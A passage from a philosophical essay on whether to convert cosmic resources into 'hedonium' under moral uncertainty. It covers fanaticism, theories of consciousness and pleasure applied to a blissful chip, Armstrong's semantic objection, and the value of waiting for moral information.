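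The simplest way to stop small credences in vast stakes from deciding is to put a limit on value. Baker objects that the limit would have to apply on every moral theory the person takes seriously, and some serious theories, such as the total view, have no such limit. Baker quotes Monton's remark that one can always imagine more orphans in need of help, and that they would matter just as much as the ones already considered. Hedonism as defined here has no limit either. A hedonist could add one, but that would create a second theory, and the person would probably keep some credence in the version without a limit.

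Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without assuming any exchange rate between theories. Suppose that each theory ranks simple gambles by expected utility, that the person does too, and that she goes along with the theories whenever none of them disagrees. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her own utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

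Every weight α is above zero, so if hedonism's utility has no upper limit, neither does the weighted sum, however small hedonism's weight, unless some other theory counts just as strongly against pleasure. A person with any credence in hedonism should therefore accept some gambles that offer a small chance of a vast amount of pleasure. But the theorem does not fix the weights, so it can't show that the accessible universe contains enough resources for hedonism to outweigh the other theories.

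A second solution puts the limit on the person's attitude to risk instead. She accepts each theory's choiceworthiness scores but converts them into utilities before averaging. Baker uses the function

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

which is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out at 100 and −100. In Baker's example, someone has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one:

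| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choiceworthiness of option A | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Choiceworthiness of option B | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 |
| Utility of option A | 9.97 | 5 | 9.97 |
| Utility of option B | 5 | 100 | 5 |

With the original scores, she should choose B, although she is 99.999% sure that A is right. With utilities, she should choose A.

The same function weakens the case for hedonium. In the running example, the break-even credence rises from 9.1% to 52.4% against the linear pluralist view, and from 0.1% to 10% against the bounded rival. But these results depend on where the curve flattens. If it flattened at 100,000 instead of 100, the break-even credences would be almost the same as without the function.

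Baker first objects that a cap on utility can hide real differences in stakes. Suppose someone has 49% credence in one theory and 51% in another. Option A is worth 100,000 on the first theory and 0 on the second, while option B is worth 0 on the first and 10,000 on the second. Intuitively, she should choose A, because the theories are almost equally likely and ten times as much is at stake on the first. But the cap converts both 100,000 and 10,000 to about 100, so A scores about 49 and B about 51. Likewise, a cap of 100 makes the linear pluralist's civilization, worth 1,000, look equal to the hedonist's hedonium, worth 10,000. A hedonist could fairly complain that the cap removes the difference her case depends on.

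A cap also creates a problem with zero points. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores made no difference under the original rule, but under a cap it can greatly change the theory's influence. If we add 500 to both of the bounded rival's scores, the civilization is worth 510 and hedonium is worth 500. Both convert to almost exactly 100, so the rival's stakes shrink from about 10 to about 0.002 and it loses nearly all its influence. Anyone who uses a cap therefore has to say what counts as zero on each theory.

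Baker's second objection is that a person should also be unsure whether to use a cap. Suppose she is 99% sure that she should and 1% sure that she should maximize expected choiceworthiness without one. If B were worth a billion according to the fanatical theory, B would score about 10,005 without the cap and 5 with it. If she averaged the two scores according to her credences, B would get about 105 and A about 10, so she would still choose B, as the fanatical theory recommends. Baker does not claim that she ought to average them, since nobody has a settled theory of how to combine rules for moral uncertainty. But supporters of the cap recommend averaging over moral theories, so they should explain why she shouldn't average here. One answer, which Baker mentions but doesn't develop, is that people should follow the correct decision theory, whatever they believe about it.

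Lara Buchak's theory of risk changes the weight given to probabilities rather than to values. If a gamble offers one prize or nothing, a cautious person might multiply the prize by the *square* of its probability. In the earlier case, hedonium has a 3% chance of being worth 10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing, while the civilization is worth 10 on both hedonism and the bounded rival. Hedonium's ordinary expected value is 300, but its risk-weighted value is 0.0009 × 10,000 = 9, so the civilization narrowly wins. Squaring the probability raises the value hedonium needs to match the civilization from about 333 to about 11,100. Baker points out that this caution can't prevent fanaticism, because a high enough value can still make up for any probability that the method doesn't reduce to zero.

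### Leaving out improbable theories

She could treat very small probabilities as zero. But the result would then depend, as it does under My Favourite Theory, on how finely she divides the theories. Suppose she ignores any theory with a credence below 1 in 10,000, and divides a 5% credence in hedonism equally among 1,000 views about which experiences are best. Each view has a credence of 1 in 20,000, so she ignores them all, although she thinks there is a 5% chance that one of them is true.

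Beckstead and Thomas present a more careful version that depends on how good the outcomes are rather than how someone describes them. If the chance of doing at least as well as an unusually good outcome is below the threshold, that outcome serves only to break ties. But then creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

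Baker summarizes three further objections to ignoring small probabilities. Yoaav Isaacs argues that it treats some terrible lotteries as small wins, such as a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom. Petra Kosonen argues that it either ranks an option above one that is at least as good in every respect or leaves anyone who does it open to exploitation through a series of trades. Pietro Cibinel argues that it either fails to prevent fanaticism or leads to circular preferences.

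Even if these objections have answers, a threshold would do little against the argument for hedonium at ordinary credences. Beckstead and Thomas use an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000. A 3% compounded credence is 3,000 times higher, and even the 0.47% from multiplying the probabilities of 24 separate steps is well above it. A threshold could stop someone with a one-in-a-million credence from filling the cosmos with hedonium, but it wouldn't help a doubtful person with an ordinary credence, for whom the question is hardest.

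Another proposal is to leave out whatever one *knows* to be false, even if one's credence in it is above zero. Pascal plausibly knows that the mugger has no magical powers, so he can keep his wallet. Baker doubts that anyone knows every high-stakes moral theory to be false. One reason is that knowledge seems to require a margin for error. If there are exactly fifty people in a hall and you judge at a glance that there are at least fifty, you don't know this, because you would probably have said the same if there had been forty-nine. Similarly, someone who rejects a theory because its stakes are just high enough to be fanatical might easily have rejected a non-fanatical theory whose stakes were one ten-millionth lower.

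A convinced pluralist might claim to know that friendship is good in itself, and hence that hedonism is false. If she does know this, she can disregard hedonism. But it would be strange to claim this knowledge while giving hedonism a 10% chance of being true. So the proposal seems to help mainly people who weren't very uncertain to begin with.

Baker also rejects normalization, because it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues' reply therefore only partly succeeds. They are right that fanaticism is a problem for everyone, but moral uncertainty raises difficulties that Pascal's mugging doesn't, because there is better evidence against magical muggers than against hedonism.

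### What one would want if hedonism were true

A different approach comes from Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*. Makins thinks the trouble starts when we take values directly from moral theories. Decision theory usually concerns how people can best get what they want, so the question should be how much a person would want an option if a given theory were true. The expected desirability of an option A is

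ED(A) = d(A|T₁) × P(T₁) + … + d(A|Tₙ) × P(Tₙ)

where d(A|T₁) is how much she would want A if the first theory were true, and P(T₁) is her credence in that theory.

Suppose that, in the running example, she imagines hedonism is true and finds she would want hedonium 100 times as much as ordinary contented lives, rather than 10,000 times. If her other desires match the original numbers, the break-even credence is 91.7% against the linear pluralist view and 10% against the bounded rival. The stakes still affect her choice, but hedonism no longer dominates it merely by assigning hedonium an enormous value. Makins adds that the method needs no common unit between theories, because all the numbers measure one person's desires. It also works for theories that don't assign values, such as the Ten Commandments.

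One obvious objection to Makins's method is that it lets people avoid a theory's demands too easily, by not caring much about the theory. Makins accepts that nothing in the method prevents this, but replies that the method concerns only whether a person's choices fit her beliefs and desires. We can still criticize her morally for what she wants. Some philosophers hold that anyone who judges an act to be right must want to do it. Makins answers that this is no problem for the method if the desire can be weak. If judging an act right always produced an overriding desire to do it, high-stakes theories would dominate again, but people who believe that it does should perhaps expect this result.

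This may be reasonable advice for someone deciding how much of her own money to give away. It is less satisfying as a way to decide the future of the cosmos, because the decision would depend partly on how strongly whoever made it cared about morality. It also does little to prevent extreme choices by someone who cares only about morality. If she would want hedonium exactly as much as hedonism implies she should, her desires reproduce the original table and its break-even credences. Makins thinks that extreme choices are unobjectionable in such a person because they reflect what she really wants, but that does not help her if she wants a reason to avoid them.

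### Theories with higher stakes

If none of these ways of avoiding fanaticism works and someone accepts it, she still shouldn't assume that it favours hedonium, because hedonism isn't the theory with the highest stakes.

On suffering-focused theories, preventing suffering matters much more than creating pleasure. Suppose hedonium has a 15% chance of working as intended, a 3% chance of suffering as intensely as it was meant to enjoy itself, and an 82% chance of feeling nothing. Someone with 20% credence in hedonism and 80% in the bounded rival should still make it, since its expected advantage is about 230. Suppose she then moves one percentage point from the bounded rival to a theory on which pleasure is worth nothing and pain counts 100 times as much as it does on hedonism. If the civilization would be free of suffering, hedonium is now worse by about 70. The 1% credence outweighs the 20%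 credence by the same kind of reasoning that was supposed to favour hedonism.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be might prevent this, but Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness even less plausible than limits on goodness, because further years of misery don't seem to become any less bad. A person who accepted a limit only on goodness would be fanatical about suffering but not about pleasure.

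Absolutist theories forbid certain acts, such as murder, whatever the consequences. Baker thinks it is natural to interpret these theories as giving such acts infinitely negative choiceworthiness, and that it is overconfident to claim to know that all of them are false. They would matter little to the choice about a lifeless solar system, but a great deal in Häggström's scenario, where making hedonium would probably kill everyone. If the theories are interpreted this way, any credence in a ban on killing innocent people would outweigh any finite amount of pleasure.

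Amplified theories, which keep another theory's rankings and ratios but raise its stakes, are hard to dismiss. Baker points out that arguments about cases or explanations can't distinguish a theory from its amplifications, leaving only intuition to tell them apart. Suppose someone with 20% credence in hedonism considers a version of the linear pluralist view with stakes a million times as high. Hedonism contributes an expected gain of 0.2 × 9,990 = 1,998 in favor of hedonium. A credence of two in a million in the amplified pluralist view is enough to cancel that gain.

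A hedonist can reply by amplifying hedonism too, but then the decision depends on how her tiny credence in one amplified theory compares with her tiny credence in another. Suppose she gives half her credence in hedonism to a version with doubled stakes, a quarter to one with four times the stakes, an eighth to one with eight times, and so on. Each version adds the same amount to the expected stakes, so the total is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. If she divides her credence in pluralism the same way, she has to compare two infinite totals, and expected choiceworthiness may give no answer. She can avoid this by letting her credences fall faster as the stakes rise, but neither hedonism nor pluralism implies how fast.

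On some theories, the stakes of a single choice are infinite. Many people will have some credence in a theory on which an option is infinitely good and some in another on which it is infinitely bad, which leaves the option's expected choiceworthiness undefined. Baker considers a form of arithmetic that allows for infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a positive and a negative infinity can be added. The expected choiceworthiness is then defined, but any theory with infinite stakes outweighs all the theories with finite stakes. Baker thinks that someone who accepted this would have to make the search for such theories a top priority, and that it would lead her from philosophy to comparative religion and mysticism.

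Fanatics about finite value will find it hard to avoid being fanatics about infinite value too. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a tiny chance of enough happy years is better than any sure benefit, the same chance of infinitely many happy years must be better still. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These people could use their resources to create a utopia, but if they were fanatics they would probably spend almost everything on research into infinite value, even as the evidence against it accumulated. They would have the same reason not to turn those resources into hedonium, because minds without memory or the ability to plan could not do research. Even a fanatic who was certain of hedonism might therefore prefer a civilization of scientists.

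## How likely it is that a hedonium design would feel anything

The running example's 15% chance that hedonium would work was made up. Specialists disagree about nearly everything that would go into a real estimate, including whether hedonism is true.

### What specialists believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 academic philosophers responded, 23% of those invited. Of the about 970 who answered the question on well-being, 53% accepted or leaned towards an objective-list theory, 19% a desire theory and 13% "hedonism/experientialism". On a related question, 77% would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine and 13% would enter it.

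About 1,020 philosophers answered a question about the nature of consciousness. A third favoured functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical world, was favoured by 22%, and 13% favoured the identity theory, which holds that conscious states are brain states. Another 7.5% favoured panpsychism, the view that even the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience. On a question about which groups have conscious members, 39% included future AI systems and 27% ruled them out.

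Consciousness researchers seem more optimistic about machines. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues surveyed 166 researchers who attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019 (*An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*). Of these, 67% thought that machines definitely or probably could be conscious. But only 26% thought the same of worms, close to the 24% of philosophers who did. The figure for worms is discouraging for hedonium, because a mind without memory, perception or language may have more in common with a worm than with a human.

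The most recently surveyed group is also the most confident. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have subjective experience. PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, which covers the same survey, reports that they gave a 73% chance that someone will create such a system. However, many of these experts study digital minds professionally, and people who think digital minds are impossible rarely enter that field, so the sample may overrepresent people who think they are possible.

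The two older surveys report shares of respondents, which are not credences. If every philosopher were 60% confident that some future AI will be conscious, 100% of them would lean towards that answer. Only 95% of the philosophers said that some adult humans are conscious, which does not mean there is a 5% chance that no adult human is. Among the consciousness researchers, 61% found predictive processing promising, 58% global workspace theory, 54% higher-order theories and 45% integrated information theory. These shares add up to 218% because respondents could call several theories promising.

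The 13% for hedonism needs similar care. If the hedonists are 70% confident on average, the average credence among all the philosophers is about 13% if everyone else gives hedonism 5%, and 22% if everyone else gives it 15%. The survey's category also includes people who think that experiences other than pleasure matter, and it leaves out the claim that we should add up pleasure across all beings, which is the second half of hedonism as defined here. Someone who deferred to the philosophers and gave both further conditions together a 50% chance would have a credence in hedonism of roughly 7% to 11%, about half the 20% in the earlier example.

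### What the main theories imply for a chip

Suppose engineers build a digital chip that runs one small process, meant to be blissful, over and over. Whether the chip feels anything depends on which theory of consciousness is correct.

According to global workspace theory, a mind consists of many specialized systems, such as those for sight, memory and speech, that share a central channel with limited capacity. Information becomes conscious when it enters the channel and reaches all the other systems. The theory doesn't rule out consciousness in digital chips. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic have found what they interpret as a workspace inside a language model, according to *The state of AI consciousness research*, an overview on the EA Forum. When they disabled it, the model's vivid first-person descriptions of experience turned flat and mechanical, but so did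 its descriptions of other characters' experiences. They take no position on whether the model feels anything. A more basic problem for the blissful chip is that Bostrom's stripped-down design leaves out most of the systems that would receive the information.

Engineers could put a few receivers back, but the theory doesn't specify how many are enough. Shiller and colleagues point out that every theory can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways, and that nobody knows how strictly to apply requirements that scientists developed for humans. If three tiny modules that share one memory register count as a workspace, hedonium is easy to make, and many household gadgets may already be conscious. Otherwise, hedonium might need much of the machinery that was supposed to make a flourishing civilization so inefficient. This uncertainty matters more for hedonium than for any existing AI system, because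 hedonium is meant to meet the requirements with as few resources as possible.

Higher-order theorists think that a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state, so a pleasure signal would need a monitor. Some of them think that most animals lack the necessary self-representation, in which case the monitor would have to be quite sophisticated. On some versions of the theory, such as David Rosenthal's, a system that represents itself as being in a state can experience that state without being in it. The most resource-efficient hedonium might then be a monitor that constantly represents the system as feeling pleasure, with no pleasure signal to monitor. Supporters of recurrent processing theory think local feedback loops are enough for experience, which is a weaker requirement, so the chip might have experiences if its circuits contain the right kind of loops.

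Integrated information theory, devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that the chip feels nothing, whatever program it runs. On this theory, consciousness is a physical network's power to influence itself as a whole. Parts of an ordinary computer affect one another only through narrow channels, a few at a time, so the machine counts as many small systems, each with almost no integrated information. Even a perfect simulation of a happy human brain would feel nothing on such hardware.

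The same theory suggests that other kinds of hedonium could be surprisingly easy to build. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a simple grid of logic gates, if large enough, would have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and concluded that such a grid would be conscious. Supporters also hold that a network can be conscious even when none of its units is firing, as long as they could fire. A hedonist who believed all this might cover planets with nearly idle grids. But the theory does not yet specify which networks feel pleasure, and a grid might have only a dull experience of empty space.

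Biological theorists doubt that computation alone can produce experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a co-author of the survey of consciousness researchers, thinks experience arises from a living body predicting and regulating its own condition to stay alive. On this view, feelings are how the body perceives whether that regulation is going well or badly. A chip has no metabolism to regulate, so if this view is right, it would not feel bliss.

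Panpsychists might allow that the chip's matter already has some experience, as all matter does. But for the chip to feel bliss, billions of faint experiences would have to combine into one subject, and panpsychists disagree about when this happens. A related group of theories identifies consciousness with physical fields. Gómez-Emilsson, who ran the survey on intense pleasures described earlier and co-founded the Qualia Research Institute, argues that each experience is a unified region of the brain's electromagnetic field. He expects a conventional chip to feel nothing, because it computes with separate switches and doesn't use such a field. Shiller and colleagues describe field theories as speculative and highly controversial.

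The table shows what the cheapest hedonium might be if each theory were true.

| Theory | Could the blissful chip feel anything? | Cheapest design |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Only if it has systems to broadcast to | Pleasure signal with the fewest receivers that count |
| Higher-order | Only if it represents its own states | Pleasure signal with a monitor, or perhaps only the monitor |
| Recurrent processing | Possibly | Small feedback circuit |
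| Integrated information | No | Densely connected physical network, perhaps nearly idle |
| Biological | No | Living tissue, with whatever keeps it alive |
| Panpsychist | Perhaps, but not necessarily as one subject | Unknown |
| Field-based | No, on conventional hardware | Material with a field of the right shape |

One chip could satisfy the first three theories, but no conventional chip would satisfy the integrated information, biological or field-based ones. Only a brain satisfies every theory in the table, since the theories were meant to explain brains. Hedonium made of happy brain tissue would therefore be the design most likely to feel something, but probably among the least efficient. Suppose a block of it had a 95% chance of working and would be worth 100 if it worked. Its expected value on hedonism would be 95, while a chip with a 10% chance of working that would be worth 10,000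 if it worked would have an expected value of 1,000. A hedonist who maximizes expected value should prefer the chip, although it would probably feel nothing.

### A direct test of two theories

Experiments might narrow the list of theories. The largest attempt so far is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on the experiment, each theory's predictions and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

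The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The images were easy to see, so the theories' supporters couldn't blame a failed prediction on a faint experience. The researchers recorded brain activity in 120 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and in 102 with MEG, which picks up magnetic fields outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

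| | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | The front of the brain plays a necessary part | Mostly at the back | The electrodes distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back and about 70% at the front, but found nothing at the front about *which* face or object it was |
| What happens while the image is visible | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | The back held information about the type of image throughout, but not about which way a face was turned. The front had a burst at the start and none at the end |
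| Which areas synchronize | The front, briefly, with areas that recognize faces and objects | Areas at the back, continuously | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory. A second measure found brief links of both kinds |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing burst at the end as the biggest problem for workspace theory. When an image vanishes, the viewer's experience plainly changes, so the workspace should have updated. Weak instruments don't easily explain the failure, because the same method picked up strong responses at the front of the brain when the image appeared. For integrated information theory, the biggest problem is the lack of continuous synchronization at the back of the brain. Its supporters accept that this prediction failed, but think the other results support their claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness.

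The test matters less for hedonium than its size suggests. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the computational or mathematical core of either theory is hard to test, so they tested claims about which parts of the brain carry it out. Supporters could give up those claims and keep the core, and only the core matters for hedonium, because a chip has no brain regions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) adds that several theories make the same predictions about the brain, which makes it hard to tell which of them a result counts against. Someone choosing a design should perhaps lower her credence in both theories a little, and she shouldn't expect the next round of tests to settle the matter. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe a version with monkeys and mice, which will allow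 closer recordings but will still test claims about brains.

### Probabilities for digital systems

A few researchers have tried to estimate how likely existing AI systems are to be conscious. In 2023, Chalmers suggested about 5% to 10% for the language models of the time. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, repeats this figure and comments that some uncertainty is warranted even though no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness.

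The most detailed estimate is from the model by Shiller and colleagues that averages over 13 stances. They start with a one in six probability that a system is conscious, then adjust it using experts' judgments of how likely the system is to have each of more than 200 indicators, such as representing itself. The resulting probabilities were 8% for the leading language models of 2024, 49% for chickens, 85% for humans and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

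Shiller and colleagues warn readers not to take these as the real probabilities, because the starting figure was arbitrary. The model is better at measuring the strength of the evidence. For the 2024 language models, the indicators were 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they weren't. Someone who started at 50% should therefore end up at about 30%, and someone who started at 1% should end up at about 0.4%. Even the 85% for humans makes sense on these terms, since it leaves out people's best evidence, their own experience.

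No one has applied the model to hedonium, but the scores for individual stances suggest that a stripped-down chip would do badly. The language models scored highest, at 57%, on the stance that treats cognitive complexity as the main sign of consciousness, and fairly well on the stance based on person-like behaviour, but hedonium would have neither trait. Their lowest scores, about 2%, included the one for the stance based on similarity to living things, and hedonium would do no better there. It would have to make up for these low scores on stances that emphasize feedback loops or simple good and bad feelings.

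Engineers could design hedonium to have as many indicators of consciousness as possible. Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 from leading theories, and *The state of AI consciousness research* reports their view that building a system with many of them looks feasible with current techniques. But an indicator is weaker evidence if someone put it there on purpose. A thermometer reading of 37°C is normally evidence of a patient's temperature, but not if the patient has been holding the thermometer under a warm tap.

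The overview also describes unpublished work by Berg and Butlin, who had AI models score anonymous descriptions of systems against six theories. Thermostats scored near zero, and humans scored highest. An AI agent that writes software scored only slightly below fish and bees. These scores measure how many relevant properties a system has, and they would mean little if all six theories were false.

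The remaining evidence comes from what systems report or choose, and hedonium could do neither. In one experiment, Berg and colleagues strengthened or weakened features inside a language model that are associated with deception. The model claimed to have experiences in 96% of its responses when these features were weakened, but in only 16% when they were strengthened. This makes it harder to dismiss the claims as an act, although the model may just be repeating what people write about themselves. Such tests also require a system that can talk. The makers of hedonium could begin with a happy digital mind that can talk and remove one component at a time, but it would lose the ability to tell them that something had gone wrong long before they finished. This is a reason to keep *s*, the chance that the machines meet the theory's conditions, well below 1 even if the theory is true.

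### What makes a state pleasant

A conscious chip might still feel no pleasure. Most of the theories above are about what makes a state conscious, so the designers would also need a theory of what makes a state feel good.

Bostrom's design keeps only reward circuitry, but wanting a reward and enjoying it can occur separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical often called the brain's pleasure signal, still showed the facial reactions of enjoying something sweet but made no effort to get it. Rats with raised dopamine worked harder for the food without seeming to like it more. Engineers who copied the wrong circuit could therefore fill a galaxy with systems that crave but feel no pleasure.

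If pleasure depends only on how a system functions, it may be fairly easy to produce. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained language models with rewards and punishments in a meaningless maze and found a single internal direction that tracks how well things are going. Pushing a model one way along this direction made its writing gloomier and less confident, even in unrelated tasks, and pushing it the other way had the opposite effect. Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety created "AI drugs", inputs designed to make a model express as much well-being as possible. These may be the closest existing thing to a prototype of hedonium. Neither result shows that the models feel anything, and *The state of AI consciousness research* stresses this limit of such evidence.

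Michael Johnson, the Qualia Research Institute's other co-founder, proposes instead that pleasantness is a simple structural property of experience, its symmetry. If he is right, the most blissful experience might be very simple. Human reward circuits would be a poor guide to it, so a functionalist design would feel good only by luck.

Some philosophers think that a being can matter morally without feeling anything. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* mentions a thin kind of desire that doesn't require consciousness and that some AI systems may already have. This could matter to a desire theorist, but a hedonist's case for hedonium depends on the pleasure being felt.

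### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, doubts that a stripped-down mind could have meaningful thoughts or feelings. He starts with a deliberately naive design, a program that sets a counter called "My_happiness" to its maximum and repeats that it has ultimate happiness. If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the same program would describe ultimate suffering, so nothing about the program itself makes it a case of happiness rather than suffering.

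Armstrong's solution is that symbols get their meaning from how they correspond to the world. If a mind's symbol for battles helps it predict battles, the mind is thinking about battles, whatever the symbol looks like. The same must hold for the parts of a happy experience. If the bliss involves a happy memory, the program has to store and retrieve memories each time it runs, because a mere label that says "memory" could be changed to "spatula". If the bliss involves expecting something good, the program must be able to be surprised, which is difficult for a process that repeats identically forever. Armstrong thinks that once the designers have added everything needed to give the symbols their meaning, they will have created rich, varied agents who happen to be very happy, and he would probably not object to those.

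Several readers of Armstrong's essay replied that meaning and feeling are different. One suggested filling the universe with humans whose brains are wired for constant pleasure. They would surely feel it, and little else would happen in their lives. Armstrong answered that if they never used their memories, it is unclear in what sense they would still be human. He may be right, but a hedonist doesn't need them to be human. A newborn baby has few concepts and can make few predictions, yet most people believe it can feel pain. If pleasure is similar, its goodness doesn't depend on what any symbol refers to.

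The objection is more serious for functionalists, who think that a state is pleasure *because* of its role. They can't remove everything the state interacts with and assume that it keeps its role. Even if Armstrong is right, hedonium would still be possible, but less efficient. If the extra machinery meant that hedonium needed ten times the resources, the break-even credence against the linear pluralist view would rise to about 50%, before allowing for any chance that the design feels nothing.

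### Whether identical copies add up

The case for hedonium assumes that two identical processes produce twice as much experience as one. If they produce only one experience that happens in two places, a galaxy of identical chips contains no more pleasure than a single chip.

Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that each identical copy of an experience adds to the total amount of experience. If the universe is large enough, every possible experience probably occurs somewhere by chance. If identical experiences counted only once, torturing someone would add no suffering to the world, because an exact copy of that suffering would exist elsewhere anyway. That conclusion is hard to believe, but the argument seems to be as much about how to count experiences morally as about how many there are.

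He also argued that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. A computer whose components partly duplicate one another may produce between one and two experiences. This creates a problem for his later suggestion that hedonium could save resources by letting minds share machinery, because the more machinery they share, the less clear it is that there are many minds.

Someone who is 80% confident that copies add up could treat hedonium as worth about 8,000 instead of 10,000, which raises the break-even credence against the linear pluralist view from 9.1% to 11.1%. A hedonist could probably do better by making each experience slightly different. Thirty independent details with two versions each, such as a faint background hum that is present or absent, would give over a billion distinct experiences. Making these differences felt would take some extra machinery, but much less than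 Armstrong has in mind.

### The range for t and s

The designers' theory must be right about both consciousness and pleasure, and *t* is the chance that it is. No theory of consciousness is close to being generally accepted, and hedonists have their own reasons to doubt illusionism. If engineers had to choose an account of consciousness today, a 15% to 40% chance of choosing a correct one seems reasonable. The upper end assumes a chip that combines several functionalist theories. If they were right about consciousness, they might have a 30% to 60% chance of also being right about pleasure, because the theory of pleasure is less developed. Multiplying these ranges puts *t* between about 5% and 24%.

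The evidence constrains *s* less. Functional rewards and workspaces seem fairly easy to build, which favours a high figure. But nobody knows how much machinery is enough, and the finished product could not report a fault. A range of 30% to 80% reflects these considerations. All these figures are judgements, and a reader who finds biological theories convincing has reason to use lower ones.

| | Cautious | Middle | Favourable |
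|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of consciousness is true | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Theory of pleasure is true, given the first | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| *t* | 4.5% | 10% | 24% |
| *s* | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| *t* × *s* | 1.4% | 5% | 19% |
| Break-even credence in hedonism, linear pluralist view | 89% | 67% | 34% |
| Break-even credence in hedonism, bounded rival | 7.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

The last two rows use the original values of the running example and assume that the civilization's members are certain to be conscious. A person whose credence in hedonism is about 10%, in line with the survey of philosophers, should reject hedonium in all three columns if the only rival is the linear pluralist view. If the only rival is the bounded view, they should make hedonium in all three columns, though the result is close in the cautious column, where a credence of 7% would be too low.

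## Whether the choice can wait

The results so far assume that someone must use her current credences to choose between hedonium and the civilization. But nobody can make hedonium yet, so she could try to find out whether hedonism is true before committing any galaxies to hedonium. Whether she should wait depends on how valuable the answer would be and how much she would lose by waiting.

### What an answer is worth

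MacAskill and colleagues adapt a method from the theory of business decisions to value "moral information". They use the term for anything that should change someone's confidence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument or an experience. In the business version, an ice-cream seller about to rent a beach stall can first pay for a weather forecast. The forecast is worth buying only if it might change his plans, and its value is how much better he expects to do with it than without it.

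If E₁ to Eₙ are the possible findings, and best(E₁) is the expected choiceworthiness of the best option after finding E₁, then

value of finding out = P(E₁) × best(E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × best(Eₙ) − best(now)

In the running example, suppose she has 20% credence in hedonism and 80% in the linear pluralist view, uses ordinary lives as the common unit, and is sure that the design works.

| | If hedonism is true (20%) | If the linear pluralist view is true (80%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
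|---|---|---|---|
| Build the civilization now | 10 | 1,000 | 802 |
| Make hedonium now | 10,000 | 1 | 2,001 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 |

Learning the truth first is worth 799 more than making hedonium now, a gain of 40%. All of the gain comes from the 80% chance that hedonium would have been a mistake. She should be willing to give up as much as 28.5% of the resources to learn the truth, since the remaining 71.5% would still be worth 2,001 to her.

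MacAskill and colleagues get similar figures for ordinary decisions. In one of their examples, the head of a foundation is 99% sure that better conditions for farmed hens have no value, but the stakes are high if she is wrong. She should be willing to spend up to 27% of a fixed budget to find out whether she is right. These figures are the most an answer is worth, and getting one may take much less.

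### What waiting costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, measured the loss from delay in potential lives. Stars are already burning, and nobody is using their energy. If a future civilization could use the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to run simulated humans, each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. With biological humans, it would still lose more than ten trillion. Bostrom points out that this is also a loss on pluralist views, as long as a large part of value is additive on those views.

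She needs to compare the *share* of resources lost by waiting with the 28.5% that the answer is worth, even though the numbers above make waiting sound reckless. Ord (2021) estimates this share in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even light sent from Earth today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Of the 20 billion galaxies still within that distance, around three pass beyond it each year, or about one part in 5 billion. Ord (2020) had already concluded in *The precipice* that such a small relative loss gives humanity no reason for a "grand strategy of haste".

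The last column of the table shows how likely she must be to learn the truth for each delay to be worthwhile. It assumes that if she learns nothing, she makes hedonium with whatever is left.

| Delay | Galaxies lost | Chance of an answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 5% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 63% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | Not worthwhile at any chance |

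A one-in-2,000 chance of settling the question would therefore justify waiting a million years. The shares are about the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard cosmological model, which Ord notes is not settled science. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), a boundary of this kind exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, no galaxy will become permanently unreachable for this reason, and less will be lost by waiting.

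Delay matters more on views that count only people who will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom explains that people alive today could benefit from space settlement only if it came soon. But hedonium in distant galaxies would do nothing for them, so these views give no reason to hurry to create it.

### High stakes and the value of finding out

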